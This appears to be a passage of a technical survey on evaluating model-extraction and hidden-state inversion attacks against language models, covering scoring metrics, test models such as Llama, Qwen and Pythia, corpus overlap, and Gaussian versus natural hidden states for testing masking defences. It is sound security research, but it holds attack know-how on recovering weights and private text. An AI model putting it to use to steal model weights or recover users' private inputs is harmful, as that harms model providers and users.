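DuFFin, the benchmark's tenth defence, measures how often the target and a suspected copy give the same answers to a set of questions, and it needs no mark. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the researchers included as a model that was not copied from the target in the experiment, agreed with the target on 70.5 percent of 508 questions. The three extracted copies agreed with it on 25 to 47 percent, so a provider using this test would have accused the wrong model.

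## How the success of an extraction is measured

Researchers score an extraction by comparing the copy's outputs with the target's on the same inputs, or by comparing the recovered weights or hidden states with the true ones. The score depends on which inputs they test and how they align the weights, and readers need to know what an uninformed guess would have scored to interpret it.

### Comparing outputs

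For an input x, a target f and a copy f̂, the relative output error is

‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

A copy that always returned zero would have a relative error of exactly 1. Researchers often report the median error over many inputs, which describes only inputs like those they tested. Shi and Fu tested their copies of gated blocks on Gaussian vectors, so their low errors may not hold for hidden states from text.

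Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs for which the copy and the target give the highest score to the same label or token. It doesn't measure any other difference between the outputs. Logits of (5, 1, 0) and (1.1, 1, 0) have the same top token, but its probability is 0.98 in the first case and 0.45 in the second. When Hasan and Vassilev put their copied GELU blocks into the original classifiers, the labels matched for 92.8 percent of images, but the centred logits typically differed by about 1.6.

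Even a perfect copy may not agree with its target 100 percent of the time. Belikov and Fedotov compared Llama 2 7B with a version in which GELO mixed and then unmixed the hidden states. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but in BF16 the two versions chose the same top token only 98.8 percent of the time. Retraining gives a looser comparison. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) describes a study in which the attacker had all the training data and settings, but the best copy agreed with its target on only 93.4 percent of inputs because training is partly random. These percentages vary with the task, so a tester needs to measure them for the model under attack.

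High agreement on ordinary inputs is much easier to achieve than agreement on all possible inputs. Jagielski and colleagues point out that realistic inputs tend to occupy a small part of the input space.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov use a definition that covers both the size and the frequency of errors. A copy is (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent to the target if

Pr[ |f̂(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

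for inputs x from a stated set. They use δ = 10⁻⁹, which a tester can check by sampling. About 3 billion random inputs without a failure would support that value with 95 percent confidence.

Testing a finite sample of inputs cannot establish that δ = 0 when the set of inputs is infinite, and computing the smallest ε that works is NP-hard. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov therefore align the recovered weights with the true ones and calculate, layer by layer, how much the remaining errors could change the output. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) uses the same method.

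Here too, the result depends on the set of inputs. In the two-unit network from the first section, changing the weight 3 to 3.01 changes the output by 0.02 at x = 1 but by 2 at x = 100. Errors also grow with depth, as Canales-Martínez and colleagues note, so a small error in each layer doesn't guarantee a small error at the output.

The layer-by-layer bound is loose, so for ReLU networks Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov also use mixed integer linear programming, an optimisation method that can find a tighter bound because these networks are piecewise linear. A failed weight alignment doesn't prove that the copy is wrong. For some networks, they couldn't align the weights even though the copy matched the target to within 2⁻⁴⁵, or about 3 · 10⁻¹⁴, in the sampling test. They suspect that these networks have symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling units.

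### Bits of agreement in logits

Carlini and colleagues score reconstructed logits by the average number of bits on which they agree with the true logits. The tester must first remove the unknown constant, for example by giving the reference token the same logit in both sets. If ẑ is the recovered logit and z the true one, the number of bits is roughly

−log₂ |ẑ − z|

If precision in bits is calculated as −log₂ of the absolute error in a logit, an error of 0.001 counts as about 10 bits. Some testers might first divide the error by the logit's absolute value, and for a logit of 16 the same error would count as about 14 bits. The two counts aren't comparable, so a score in bits should be reported with its formula.

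The average can also hide large errors. Errors of 2⁻³⁰ and 2⁻⁶ average 18 bits, which corresponds to an error of 2⁻¹⁸, but the larger one is 0.016, about 4,000 times that.

### Aligning an output matrix

A recovered output matrix W̃ may be correct up to an unknown linear transformation, so the tester looks for the h × h matrix T that makes W̃ · T as close as possible to the true W. The score is the RMS error

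‖W̃ · T − W‖ / √(l · h)

where l is the number of rows and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

In the toy model, W has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1), and the recovered matrix W̃ has the rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). Comparing them directly gives an RMS error of 2.87, while a matrix of zeros would have a lower error, 1.06. However, multiplying W̃ by the matrix T with rows (−0.2, 0.6) and (0.4, −0.2) gives exactly W, so the recovery is perfect after alignment, even though the direct comparison makes it look worthless.

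Alignment can also make a worthless recovery look good. Suppose an attacker who has learned nothing submits the rows (0, 0), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The tester's best T has the rows (1, 1) and (2, −1), which are the last two rows of the true W. The aligned matrix then reproduces those two rows exactly, accounts for 7/9 of W's squared size, and has an RMS error of only 0.5.

That guess was lucky, but fitting T also improves the scores of random guesses. The fit projects each column of W onto the h-dimensional space spanned by the columns of the guess. If that space is random, it captures on average h/l of the squared length of a column with l entries. This share is half in the toy model and 13 percent for LLaMA-7B, where W has 32,000 rows and the width h is 4,096. If a tester scored only 5,000 of those rows, a random guess would capture 82 percent, and its error would be less than half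 that of a zero matrix. With l = h, almost any guess would fit perfectly.

The baseline should be a random matrix with the same shape as the extracted matrix, aligned in the same way. Carlini and colleagues don't specify whether they aligned their randomly initialised baseline, though alignment would make little difference for LLaMA-7B.

A tester can also fit T on some rows and measure the error on the others. In the toy model, the first two rows of the correct recovery determine T, and T then reproduces the other two. The worthless guess has only zeros in its first two rows, so fitting T to them gives no information about the other two.

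Least-squares alignment also removes any error in the lengths and angles of the rows. If an attacker claims to have recovered W up to a rotation, the tester should allow only rotations and reflections.

### Matching hidden units

For a feed-forward block, the tester has to decide which recovered unit corresponds to which true one. Hasan and Vassilev scale all weight directions to length 1 and compute

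max over π of (1/m) Σ_j |û_π(j) · u_j|

Here u_j is a true direction, û_π(j) is the recovered direction paired with it, m is the number of units, and π is a one-to-one pairing. Because of the absolute value, a direction recovered with the opposite sign still counts as a match. They also report the share of pairs with a cosine of at least 0.90. This helps because an average of 0.92 could mean that every direction scores 0.92, or that 90 percent score 1 and the rest score 0.2.

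Shi and Fu instead take the pair with the highest cosine, set it aside, and repeat with the remaining directions. When directions are similar, this greedy method can give a different result from choosing the pairing with the highest total cosine. Suppose the true directions lie at 26 and 70 degrees in a plane and the recovered ones at 0 and 44 degrees. The greedy method pairs 44 with 26 first, which leaves 0 with 70, and the cosines are 0.95 and 0.34. The pairing with the highest total matches 0 with 26 and 44 with 70, and both cosines are 0.90.

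Matching raises the score of a random guess. Two random directions in 64 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.10, but two random sets of 128 directions would score roughly 0.3 after the best pairing. Hasan and Vassilev measured an alignment of about 0.33 under rounding or noise before they lengthened the step, so that result was close to the score of a random guess.

### Counting stored values

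The strictest test rounds each recovered weight ŵ to the model's storage format and counts how many equal the stored weight w:

(1/N) Σ_i [round(ŵ_i) = w_i]

The bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of weights. Testers also measure near misses in units in the last place (ULPs). One ULP is the gap between neighbouring numbers in the format. Between 1 and 2, this gap is 0.0078 in BF16, 0.00098 in FP16 and 0.00000012 in FP32. An error of 0.001 is a fraction of one ULP in BF16 but about 8,400 ULPs in FP32, so Shi and Fu warn against comparing ULP counts across formats.

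The measured accuracy also depends on which entries are counted. For Qwen blocks run in 64-bit arithmetic, Shi and Fu found 84 to 97 percent of the entries in each recovered matrix within one ULP, counting even those near zero. For Gemma, they found 89 to 91 percent, but counted only entries at least 5 percent as large as the largest in their row. The two sets of figures therefore can't show which recovery was better.

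Independent Gaussian guesses with the right spread would match about 0.1 percent of BF16 weights exactly. Shi and Fu recovered 2.19 percent of the weights from the Qwen block running in BF16, which is well above this baseline but far from a copy of the stored weights.

A score of 100 percent can still leave some stored bits undetermined, because doubling a row of W_up and halving the matching column of W_down leaves the model's output unchanged, and the new values normally still fit the BF16 format. Shi and Fu remove these power-of-two differences and paired sign changes before they count matches. *SNIFF* (2020), which studies attacks that cause hardware faults, uses the term "exact extraction" only for a copy with the same architecture and weight values.

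### Inner products between hidden states

Belikov and Fedotov score recovered hidden states partly by their pairwise inner products. With the true states as the rows of H and the matched estimates as the rows of Ĥ, the error is

‖ĤĤᵀ − HHᵀ‖ / ‖HHᵀ‖

The inner-product error can't detect a rotation of all the states. Suppose the true states are (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the attacker recovers (−2, 1) and (−1, 3). Both pairs have squared lengths 5 and 10 and an inner product of 5, so the error is zero, even though each estimate is perpendicular to its true state. Cosine similarity detects this failure but doesn't depend on length. If an attacker doubles every true state, all the cosines are 1 but the inner-product error is 3.

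### Medians, counts and the choice of run

The median cosine can be near 1 even when the worst is near 0.05, as in Shi and Fu's BF16 test on Qwen. With 3,072 units, more than 1,500 could be badly wrong without affecting the median, so a tester should also report the minimum and the number of units below a stated threshold.

A full count of recovered directions doesn't prove that an extraction succeeded. Shi and Fu's procedure stops when it has as many different candidates as the block has units, and it treats two candidates as duplicates only if their cosine is at least 0.9995. Two estimates of the same direction that are 2 degrees apart would count as two units, so another unit could still be missing. In their tests with rounded outputs, the FP16 version found all 3,072 candidates and the FP32 version found 3,071, but the median output error was more than twice as high for FP16.

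A tester who knows the true weights can also make an attack look better by using them to choose among runs. If ten runs have alignments between 0.3 and 0.95, an attacker who can't tell them apart has one chance in ten of choosing the best. Hasan and Vassilev avoid this by keeping the run that best fits the measured Hessians, since an attacker can check that fit too. Shi and Fu choose between finished versions using 4,096 fresh queries, then score the chosen version on another 4,096.

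The true weights can also influence a result in less obvious ways. Hasan and Vassilev chose sixteen mixtures and a step of 0.01 after seeing how well different settings recovered the true directions. The advantage was probably small, because an attacker could choose settings by practising on their own model, and these settings worked on three separately trained models for each activation. Belikov and Fedotov's 95th-percentile cosine has a related problem, because it describes the best-recovered states, and an attacker would need another way to recognise them.

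### What each score supports

The table is for the case where the whole model or block gets a near-perfect score. It omits two measures, bits of agreement and inner-product error, because they are used to evaluate recovered logits and hidden states rather than a copy of the model.

| Measure | Same outputs on tested inputs | Same outputs everywhere | Same parameters | Same stored bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
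| Top-1 agreement | Top choice only | No | No | No |
| Relative output error | Yes | No | No | No |
| Error bound from aligned weights | Yes | Within the stated set | Approximately, up to symmetries | No |
| Error after least-squares alignment | No | No | Up to a linear transformation | No |
| Cosine after matching | No | No | Directions only | No |
| Exact match of every stored value | Yes, apart from rounding | Yes, apart from rounding | Up to symmetries | Up to symmetries |

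### What a report should state

A report should specify what the attacker can send and receive, and what they know beforehand. For example, Shi and Fu assume an attacker who can query a single block, so their success rate isn't comparable with one for an attacker who sends text to an API.

A paper should define its query count and include the queries used to choose between results. Hasan and Vassilev's sixteen mixtures share the same 8,193 queries, but measuring each one separately would have taken 131,088. Shi and Fu report about 477,000 queries for the final fitting of three Qwen layers and, separately, another 10.5 million for comparing candidate results. For a paid API, the number of tokens also matters.

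A report of an extraction should give the numerical precision of the target's arithmetic, returned outputs and stored weights, since these can differ. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the polynomial-time attacks on ReLU networks typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic, and says they do not apply to its own larger 16-bit models.

Coverage is the share of all layers, inputs, outputs and weights that the attack recovered, with missed units counted in the total. Repeated attacks on the same model should be counted separately from attacks on newly trained models. Hasan and Vassilev did both, three times each for each activation function. For GELU, the average alignment had a standard deviation of 0.021 across attacks on one model and 0.014 across models. Shi and Fu's single runs don't show how often their attack would succeed.

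The baseline has to be aligned or matched in the same way as the result. The baseline for a copied block could be a copy fitted around random directions with the same number of queries. For a fine-tuned model, the baseline should be the public model the developer started from, which may already agree with the target on most inputs.

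## Which open models and text corpora serve as test subjects

Most measures of success compare a recovered value with the true one, so testers need a model whose weights and hidden states they can inspect. Open models also let testers choose the numerical precision, whereas a customer of a closed service gets one setting and usually doesn't know which. Shi and Fu, for example, could run one Qwen block in 64-bit numbers, run it again with only the returned vector rounded, and then run it in BF16 throughout.

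Researchers can test extraction attacks on models with public weights without taking anyone's secrets. A provider's permission makes it acceptable to attack a proprietary model too, but practical problems remain. Carlini and colleagues deleted the GPT-3.5 logprobs from their authorised attack for security reasons, so when they later devised their test for LayerNorm, they could try it on the data from ada and babbage but not on GPT-3.5.

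### The models

The table lists the main models by study. Sizes are in parameters.

| Study | Model | Width | Activation | Number format | Part tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | GPT-2 Small (124M), XL (1.5B) | 768; 1,600 | GELU | FP32 | Output matrix |
| Carlini and colleagues | Pythia 1.4B, 6.9B | 2,048; 4,096 | GELU | FP16 | Output matrix |
| Carlini and colleagues | LLaMA 7B, 65B | 4,096; 8,192 | SwiGLU | FP16 | Output matrix |
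| Yang and colleagues | OPT, 125M to 6.7B | 768 to 4,096 | ReLU as released | BF16 | Feed-forward weights, all layers |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, 13B | 4,096; 5,120 | SwiGLU | BF16 | Feed-forward weights, all layers |
| Belikov and Fedotov | Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | SwiGLU | FP32, FP16 and BF16 for accuracy tests | Hidden states, layer 10 |
| Bell | Mistral-7B | 4,096 | SwiGLU | – | Hidden states, layer 16 |
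| Shi and Fu | Qwen3-0.6B | 1,024 | SwiGLU | BF16 weights, mostly FP64 arithmetic | Feed-forward blocks, layers 0 to 5 |
| Shi and Fu | Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | SwiGLU | BF16 weights, FP64 arithmetic | Feed-forward block, layer 2 |
| Shi and Fu | Gemma-3-1B | 1,152 | GeGLU | BF16 weights, FP64 arithmetic | Feed-forward block, layer 2 |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 2,048 | SwiGLU | Mostly 4-bit weights | Final hidden state |

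Researchers often test on the models that earlier work used. Yang and colleagues chose OPT and Llama because the TaylorMLP paper had used them. Their attack compares derivatives of different orders, and they describe it for smooth activation functions such as SiLU and GELU. OPT is an odd subject for this attack because Meta released it with ReLU, whose second derivative is zero wherever it is defined. The OPT results therefore probably come from OPT's weights combined with a smooth activation, which would make them weaker evidence about the released models.

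The tests on gated blocks also cover few layers. Shi and Fu attacked no layer past the sixth in any model, although Llama-3.2-1B has 16, so it is unclear whether later blocks are as easy to recover.

For Llama and Gemma, Shi and Fu used copies reposted by Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software. A repost can differ from the original if someone has converted or edited the file. A difference wouldn't affect the error measurements, since the target and the correct answers came from the same file, but it could mean that the recovered weights aren't exactly Meta's or Google's. A tester can check this by comparing the copy with the official file. Shi and Fu name the exact revision of the Qwen and Llama files, but only the repository for Gemma.

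They also converted the weights from BF16 to 64-bit numbers, which leaves the weights unchanged because every BF16 number has an exact 64-bit equivalent. But the block then computes its products and sums far more precisely than a commercial server would. The 64-bit results therefore come from a block that has the original weights but that providers are unlikely to serve.

### From small open models to large closed ones

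The rank argument carries over best to larger models because it depends on the width being smaller than the vocabulary, not on the model's depth or total size. Carlini and colleagues confirmed it at widths from 768 to 8,192 and then on production models. The number of queries grows roughly with the square of the width. At four logits per query, raising the width from 4,096 to 16,384 increases it from about 4.2 million to 67 million.

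Attacks on gated blocks are harder to extrapolate. Shi and Fu extended their Qwen recovery from 192 to 1,024 inputs with 7.6 million queries. With the same settings, extending it to 16,384 inputs would take about 1.5 billion queries. But those settings may not carry over. Shi and Fu varied them by model, adding up to 192 inputs at a time for Qwen, 128 for Llama and 64 for Gemma, and they offer no general rule. Fitting was also easier because most of Qwen's gate directions were far enough apart to fit one at a time, and the largest groups of similar directions had about 100 members. A larger model might have bigger groups.

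Results from an older model can be misleading for reasons unrelated to its size. Bell took a hidden state from the middle of each of ten models, which ranged from 124 million to 14.8 billion parameters, and found the 128 directions in which small changes most affected the model's loss. Bell then either removed those directions or kept only them. In the seven newer models, removing the directions damaged the predictions far less than keeping only them. In Mistral-7B, for example, the predictions changed by 0.06 nats when Bell removed the directions and by several nats when Bell kept only them. In the three GPT-2 models, removing the directions did more damage.

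This difference affected the test of a defence that adds noise concentrated in a few directions. The noise appeared to protect Mistral-7B until the attacker took it into account. On GPT-2 Small, the same kind of noise did no better than the alternatives, even against an attacker who ignored it. Testing only GPT-2 would not have revealed the apparent protection or why it was false.

Uneven sample sizes weaken Bell's comparison. Bell estimated the sensitive directions from 2,000 examples for models of up to 3 billion parameters, but from only 200 for the larger ones. Because 200 examples span at most 200 directions, the small sample partly explains why 128 directions captured over 99 percent of the measured variation in the larger models. Sample size doesn't explain the reversal in GPT-2, though, because TinyLlama and Phi-2 had 2,000 examples and still behaved like the newer models.

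Mixture-of-experts models are a larger gap in the tests, though not for the attack on the output matrix. A router selects which feed-forward blocks process each token, so an attacker who queried a whole mixture-of-experts layer would see the output jump whenever a small step changed the selection. With Shi and Fu's step of 0.003, a jump of 0.01 in one of the four readings would look like a curvature of about 280. The attacker would also have to reach every expert, including those the router seldom selects. Bell's ten models include one mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, but Bell studied the privacy of its hidden states. None of the weight-recovery tests in the table used a mixture-of-experts model.

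Commercial servers also process many users' requests in one batch. The batch size can change the order in which a processor adds numbers, so the same prompt may give slightly different logits each time. These variations barely affect a rank estimate, but they could cause large errors in an attack that divides small differences by the square of the step size.

Low-precision testing also varies between attacks. Carlini and colleagues recovered the width of LLaMA-7B with 4-bit weights. Alhalawani and colleagues attacked a Llama model quantized for a small device, with 6-bit weights in the output matrix and 8-bit inputs to it. The attacks on gated blocks were tested only down to 16 bits, where the errors were already much larger than at higher precision.

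### Three uses of text

Researchers need text to produce hidden states, to train attacks that learn from examples, and to score the results. For the rank attack, any varied prompts work, and Carlini and colleagues used random ones. The choice of text matters more when an attack exploits regularities in the hidden states. Belikov and Fedotov produced their hidden states from OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages linked on Reddit.

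Bell used passages of 32 or 64 tokens in the style of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The attacker had to find the right passage in a bank with 50,000 others. Most passages in such a bank have little in common, but a real attacker may want to distinguish two messages that differ only in a name or an amount of money. A tester could measure how well an attack does this by adding near-copies of each passage to the bank.

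A learned attacker needs many pairs of texts and hidden states for training. Alhalawani and colleagues drew most of their texts from public collections of instructions, questions and conversations. The text used for scoring has to be new to the attacker, but corpora with different names can contain the same text. The Pile, a large collection assembled by the research group EleutherAI, includes OpenWebText2 and English Wikipedia, so an attacker trained on the Pile and scored on WikiText has probably been trained on many of the test articles.

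### How overlap inflates a score

Exact duplicates are the simplest problem. In Belikov and Fedotov's collection, 16.4 percent of the states repeated an earlier one, mostly because of special tokens. If a tester split such a collection at random, an attacker could get roughly 16 percent of the test states right just by looking them up in a table of the training states.

After Belikov and Fedotov removed those tokens, the most frequent repeats were states for a bare space, "The", a line break and "A", all common ways to begin a text. A state depends only on the tokens up to its position, so all texts that open with "The" have the same state at that token, and two web pages with the same first sentence have the same state at every token in it. Removing duplicate documents would not eliminate these repeats, so the tester also has to compare openings.

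Hidden states from the same text are also related, even when they aren't identical, and Belikov and Fedotov's learned attacker could exploit this. Splitting the data by document instead of by token prevents the attacker from training on part of a sentence and being scored on the rest.

A paper that reports separate training and test scores should also describe clearly what the test data contains. In Belikov and Fedotov's easiest test, in which the attacker had to detect the texts in a batch, the Qwen version scored 0.83 in training and 0.76 in validation. They describe the validation data as held-out mixtures, which could mean mixtures of new texts or new mixtures of texts used in training, a weaker test.

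Shared templates can have a larger effect. Alhalawani and colleagues made 120,750 electromagnetic recordings for their main test, but used only 50 words and one prompt template. Because the same word in the same template always produces the same hidden state, the recordings covered only 50 states. They divided the recordings at random, which put all 50 states in the training set. The network reached 94.3 percent accuracy when it predicted the hidden state and ranked the whole vocabulary. That figure measures how well it recognises a familiar state in a new recording. Their separate test on unfamiliar words gave much lower scores.

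Sharing a template also makes hidden states more alike. The average cosine similarity between two different words was 0.71 in the same template and 0.60 in different ones. A network that had learned only the template would therefore seem closer to the right answer. Alhalawani and colleagues partly avoided this problem by excluding all 17 of their recording templates from their prompt inverter's training data.

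### Text that the target has already seen

The test text may also have been in the target model's training data. This doesn't affect an attack that only solves linear equations, but it can help one that uses the model's predictions. Thomas and colleagues, for example, tried the model's most probable tokens first. A model that has memorised a passage gives each correct token a high probability, so the search would end sooner than for a private message. Memorised text can also raise the agreement between a copy and its target, because a small error in the copy rarely changes the top token when the target gives that token a high probability.

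An inverter built on a pretrained model adds another source of overlap, because it may complete a well-known sentence from a few correct words instead of recovering the rest from the hidden state. A tester can check for this by giving the inverter the hidden state of a different prompt and measuring how much of the original text it still produces.

The right test text depends on the model's training data. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages linked from Reddit but removed Wikipedia pages, so WikiText is a cleaner test for GPT-2 than OpenWebText2. Meta has not published Llama 2's training text, so outsiders cannot tell how much of OpenWebText2 it includes.

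When a model's training data is published, a tester can compare an attack's success on that data with its success on text the model was not trained on. EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile and released the order of the training data, along with a checkpoint for every thousand training steps. The Pile also has validation text, drawn from the same sources but not used in training. A tester can use this text for the comparison after searching the training data for copies of the validation passages.

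Testers can make an even closer comparison by attacking checkpoints from just before and after the model trained on a passage. If the passage appeared at step 80,500, they can use the checkpoints from steps 80,000 and 81,000. Suppose recovery rises from 60 to 66 percent for passages the model trained on between those steps, and from 60 to 61 percent for passages it did not train on. About 5 points of the increase would come from training on the text. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, including OLMoE, so testers can search that data for overlap too.

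### A minimum test set

No single model covers all these points, but a small set could cover most of them.

| Include | Reason |
|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | Its training text and checkpoints are public, and there are earlier output-matrix results for comparison |
| Qwen3-0.6B and a larger Qwen3 model | Both have gated blocks, so the pair shows how cost and error grow within one design |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | It has a router and published training text |
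| An early, a middle and a late layer of each | Tests on gated blocks have covered only early layers |
| 64-bit arithmetic and a format used in service, with changing batches | The comparison separates a failure of the method from the effects of rounding |
| Text from two sources, split by document, with shared openings removed | An attacker can't score by looking up states from training |
| Some templates and one source kept out of the attacker's training | The score then covers unfamiliar wording and subjects |
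| Passages that the target has seen and passages that it hasn't | The difference shows how much memorisation helps |

A tester can skip the row on the attacker's training if the attack has no learned component. GPT-2 is still useful for comparison with older results, but it shouldn't be the only model tested, since it was the exception in both Carlini and colleagues' width estimates and Bell's tests. The larger Qwen3 model would require the most compute, which a tester could limit by attacking a single block.

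## Natural and synthetic hidden states as test data

Many extraction tests need vectors to serve as a model's hidden states or as the inputs to one of its blocks. A tester can run text through an open model and record the natural states, or draw synthetic ones from a random-number generator, usually with independent Gaussian coordinates. Synthetic states take almost no compute to generate, and the tester knows their distribution exactly. They also differ from natural states in several ways that can help or hinder the attacker, depending on the attack.

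### Repeats and lengths

Belikov and Fedotov counted exact repeats among the natural hidden states they used to test GELO, about 10 million states from the tenth layer of Llama 2 7B. Repeats made up 16.4 percent of the states when special tokens were included and 0.148 percent when they were excluded. Independent Gaussian vectors with 4,096 coordinates would practically never repeat.

Belikov and Fedotov then measured the lengths of 3.5 million distinct natural states. The average was 24.18 and the standard deviation was 0.95, or 3.9 percent of the average. Gaussian vectors with many coordinates also have nearly equal lengths, because the random differences between coordinates average out. With 4,096 independent coordinates of equal variance, the standard deviation of the length is about 1/√(2 · 4,096) of the average, or 1.1 percent. They treat the narrow range of the natural lengths as evidence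 that the states are not Gaussian, but these lengths vary more than those of a plain Gaussian.

### The participation ratio

To estimate how many directions the states use, Belikov and Fedotov applied principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated and gives the variance λᵢ along each one. They summarised these variances by the participation ratio:

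(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

If k directions have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is k. The ratio was 123 for the Llama states, which have 4,096 coordinates. Belikov and Fedotov conclude that the states effectively lie on a low-dimensional manifold, a smooth and possibly curved surface.

The participation ratio can, however, be much lower than the rank of the data. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and 99 others have a variance of 1. The variances add up to 199 and their squares to 10,099, so the ratio is 199²/10,099, or 3.9, although the data fill 100 dimensions. A ratio of 123 could come from data that fill all 4,096 dimensions, with a variance of 400 in one direction and 1 in each of the rest. The 123 strongest directions would then hold under 12 percent of the total variance. The same ratio could also come from data with equal variance in 123 directions and none in the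 rest. To tell these cases apart, a tester would have to report how much of the variance the strongest 10, 100 and 1,000 directions hold.

The ratio doesn't measure the dimension of a curved surface either. Points spread evenly around a circle have a ratio of 2, although a single number, the angle, locates each of them. The figure of 123 shows that the variance differs greatly between directions, but not that most directions have none. In the final layer of the older LLaMA-7B, most directions do have some variance, since Carlini and colleagues recovered the full width of 4,096 from that model's logits.

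Belikov and Fedotov also suggest that an attacker could keep only the 123 strongest directions and solve a 123 × 123 unmixing problem. But GELO's secret matrix has one row and one column for each token in the batch, so dropping the other directions would leave the attacker with just as many tokens to separate and less data about each one.

### Very large coordinates

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few coordinates in the same model are thousands of times larger than the rest. In Llama 2 7B, the two largest values measured were 2,622 and 1,547, while the median was 0.2. Such values appeared only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They emerged in layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero, the model's predictions collapsed.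 Replacing them with their averages changed almost nothing, so they evidently act as constants and don't store information about the text.

Other models have similar features in different places. In Mixtral-8x7B, very large values also occur at words such as "and" and "of". *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that certain coordinates in GPT-2 Medium are unusually large at every token position and most extreme at the first position. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the largest values in LLaMA, GPT-2 and Qwen models occur at fixed coordinates, whatever the input.

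These values are hard to reconcile with the lengths that Belikov and Fedotov report. A single vector of length 2,600 among their 3.5 million would have raised the standard deviation to about 1.4, well above the 0.95 they measured. Their filtering may have removed all such vectors, or they may have recorded the states after RMSNorm, since GELO masks the vectors that enter the attention projections. In the second case, the narrow range of lengths would come mostly from the architecture rather than the text. They don't specify which states they used.

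A few such vectors would also greatly reduce the participation ratio. Suppose one state in a thousand had a value of 2,600 in one coordinate, and the rest had values near zero there. The variance of that coordinate would be about 6,750, while all the other variance together would be at most about 585, the square of the typical length. The participation ratio would fall from 123 to below 1.2, even though 99.9 percent of the states hadn't changed.

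A Gaussian with the same mean and covariance would imitate this coordinate poorly. The synthetic values would have a standard deviation of about 82 and would practically never reach 2,600. They would reproduce the average size of the variation but not its concentration in a few tokens.

### Unequal directions

Bell compared the directions in which hidden states differ between prompts with the directions to which the model's predictions are most sensitive. In the middle layer of Mistral-7B, noise along the best single direction should hide differences between prompts about 148 times as efficiently as evenly spread noise with the same predicted damage to the output. The exact figure is uncertain because Bell estimated the sensitive directions from only 200 examples.

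If the differences between prompts were equally large in all directions, any k of the d directions would contain about √(k/d) of the distance between two states. Bell found that the 128 directions most important for predictions contained close to this share in ten models. But the differences were far from equal when Bell measured them over all directions together. Synthetic states can therefore match natural ones on this simple statistic even if their differences are spread across the directions in an unrealistic way.

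The shape of noise may matter in a similar way. An inverter that read a whole sequence of natural GPT-2 states recovered 22.6 percent of the texts exactly after Bell added equal noise to every coordinate. It recovered none when Bell adjusted the noise to each coordinate's effect on the predictions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shape, because the total amount of noise differed between the two tests even though the nominal setting was the same.

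### Gaussian states make masking look safer

Tests on Gaussian states would miss the main weakness that blind source separation exploits. Independent component analysis (ICA) can tolerate one Gaussian source, but it can't separate two or more, because rotating them doesn't change their distribution. For example, two independent standard Gaussian values are equally likely to be (5, 0) or (3, 4), and a rotation turns one pair into the other.

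Matching the covariance doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the rows of H are independent draws from a Gaussian with a mean of zero and the same covariance as natural states. If A is orthogonal, the squared weights in each of its rows add up to 1, so every row of AH has the same covariance as the rows of H. The rows of AH are also independent, so AH has exactly the same distribution as H. An attacker who knew this distribution would still learn nothing about A from AH.

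If the mean isn't zero, the attacker can learn a little more. Each mixed row contains the common mean multiplied by the sum of that row's mixing weights, so the attacker can estimate those sums. A batch of 512 tokens gives about 500 sums, while a 512 × 512 rotation has 130,816 free parameters.

A tester who used Gaussian states would therefore find that orthogonal mixing resists ICA even without shields. But on natural states with weak shielding, ICA recovered about one state in twenty almost exactly. A learned attacker can also exploit links between tokens of the same text, which independent Gaussian draws lack.

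Even the natural-state tests involved some editing of the states. For attacks with known rows, Belikov and Fedotov describe subtracting each coordinate's average over the batch before mixing the states, which the real protocol doesn't do. The subtraction removes a component that the tokens share, and it is unclear whether this made the attacks easier or harder.

The distribution of the shields matters too. In one comparison, Belikov and Fedotov used shields that made up 5 percent of the rows and were ten times as long as an average state. They then trained an attacker to detect which texts were in the batch. The table shows the probability it assigned to the correct texts in validation, where guessing would give 0.0625.

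| Shields | Attacker using Llama 2 | Attacker using Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Student-t, which produces more extreme values | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Resembling real hidden states | 0.23 | 0.26 |

Shields that resembled real states hid the texts best, probably because the attacker had more trouble telling them apart from the data. A defender who tested only Gaussian shields would have underestimated how well shields of this size can hide texts.

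### Attacks that look easier on Gaussian states

For other attacks, synthetic states have the opposite effect and make the attack look more accurate than it is. The attack on a model's width needs hidden states that extend well beyond the rounding error in every direction, and Gaussian states always do. For 10,000 Gaussian states with 768 coordinates of unit variance, the singular values would run from about 72 to 128, so the smallest would be more than half the largest. In GPT-2 Small, which has this width, natural states extended so little in eleven directions that the attack missed them. A test on Gaussian states would have returned the full width and failed to reveal this problem.

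Gaussian states also make it too easy to pick the right prompt from a list. Two independent Gaussian vectors with 4,096 coordinates are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about ±0.016. Alhalawani and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.60 between the final states for different words in a Llama model. At that cosine, the typical distance between vectors of length 1 falls from 1.41 to 0.89. The same amount of noise would therefore confuse an attacker more often on natural states, so a test on Gaussian states would make the defence look weaker than it is.

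### Block inputs that text may never produce

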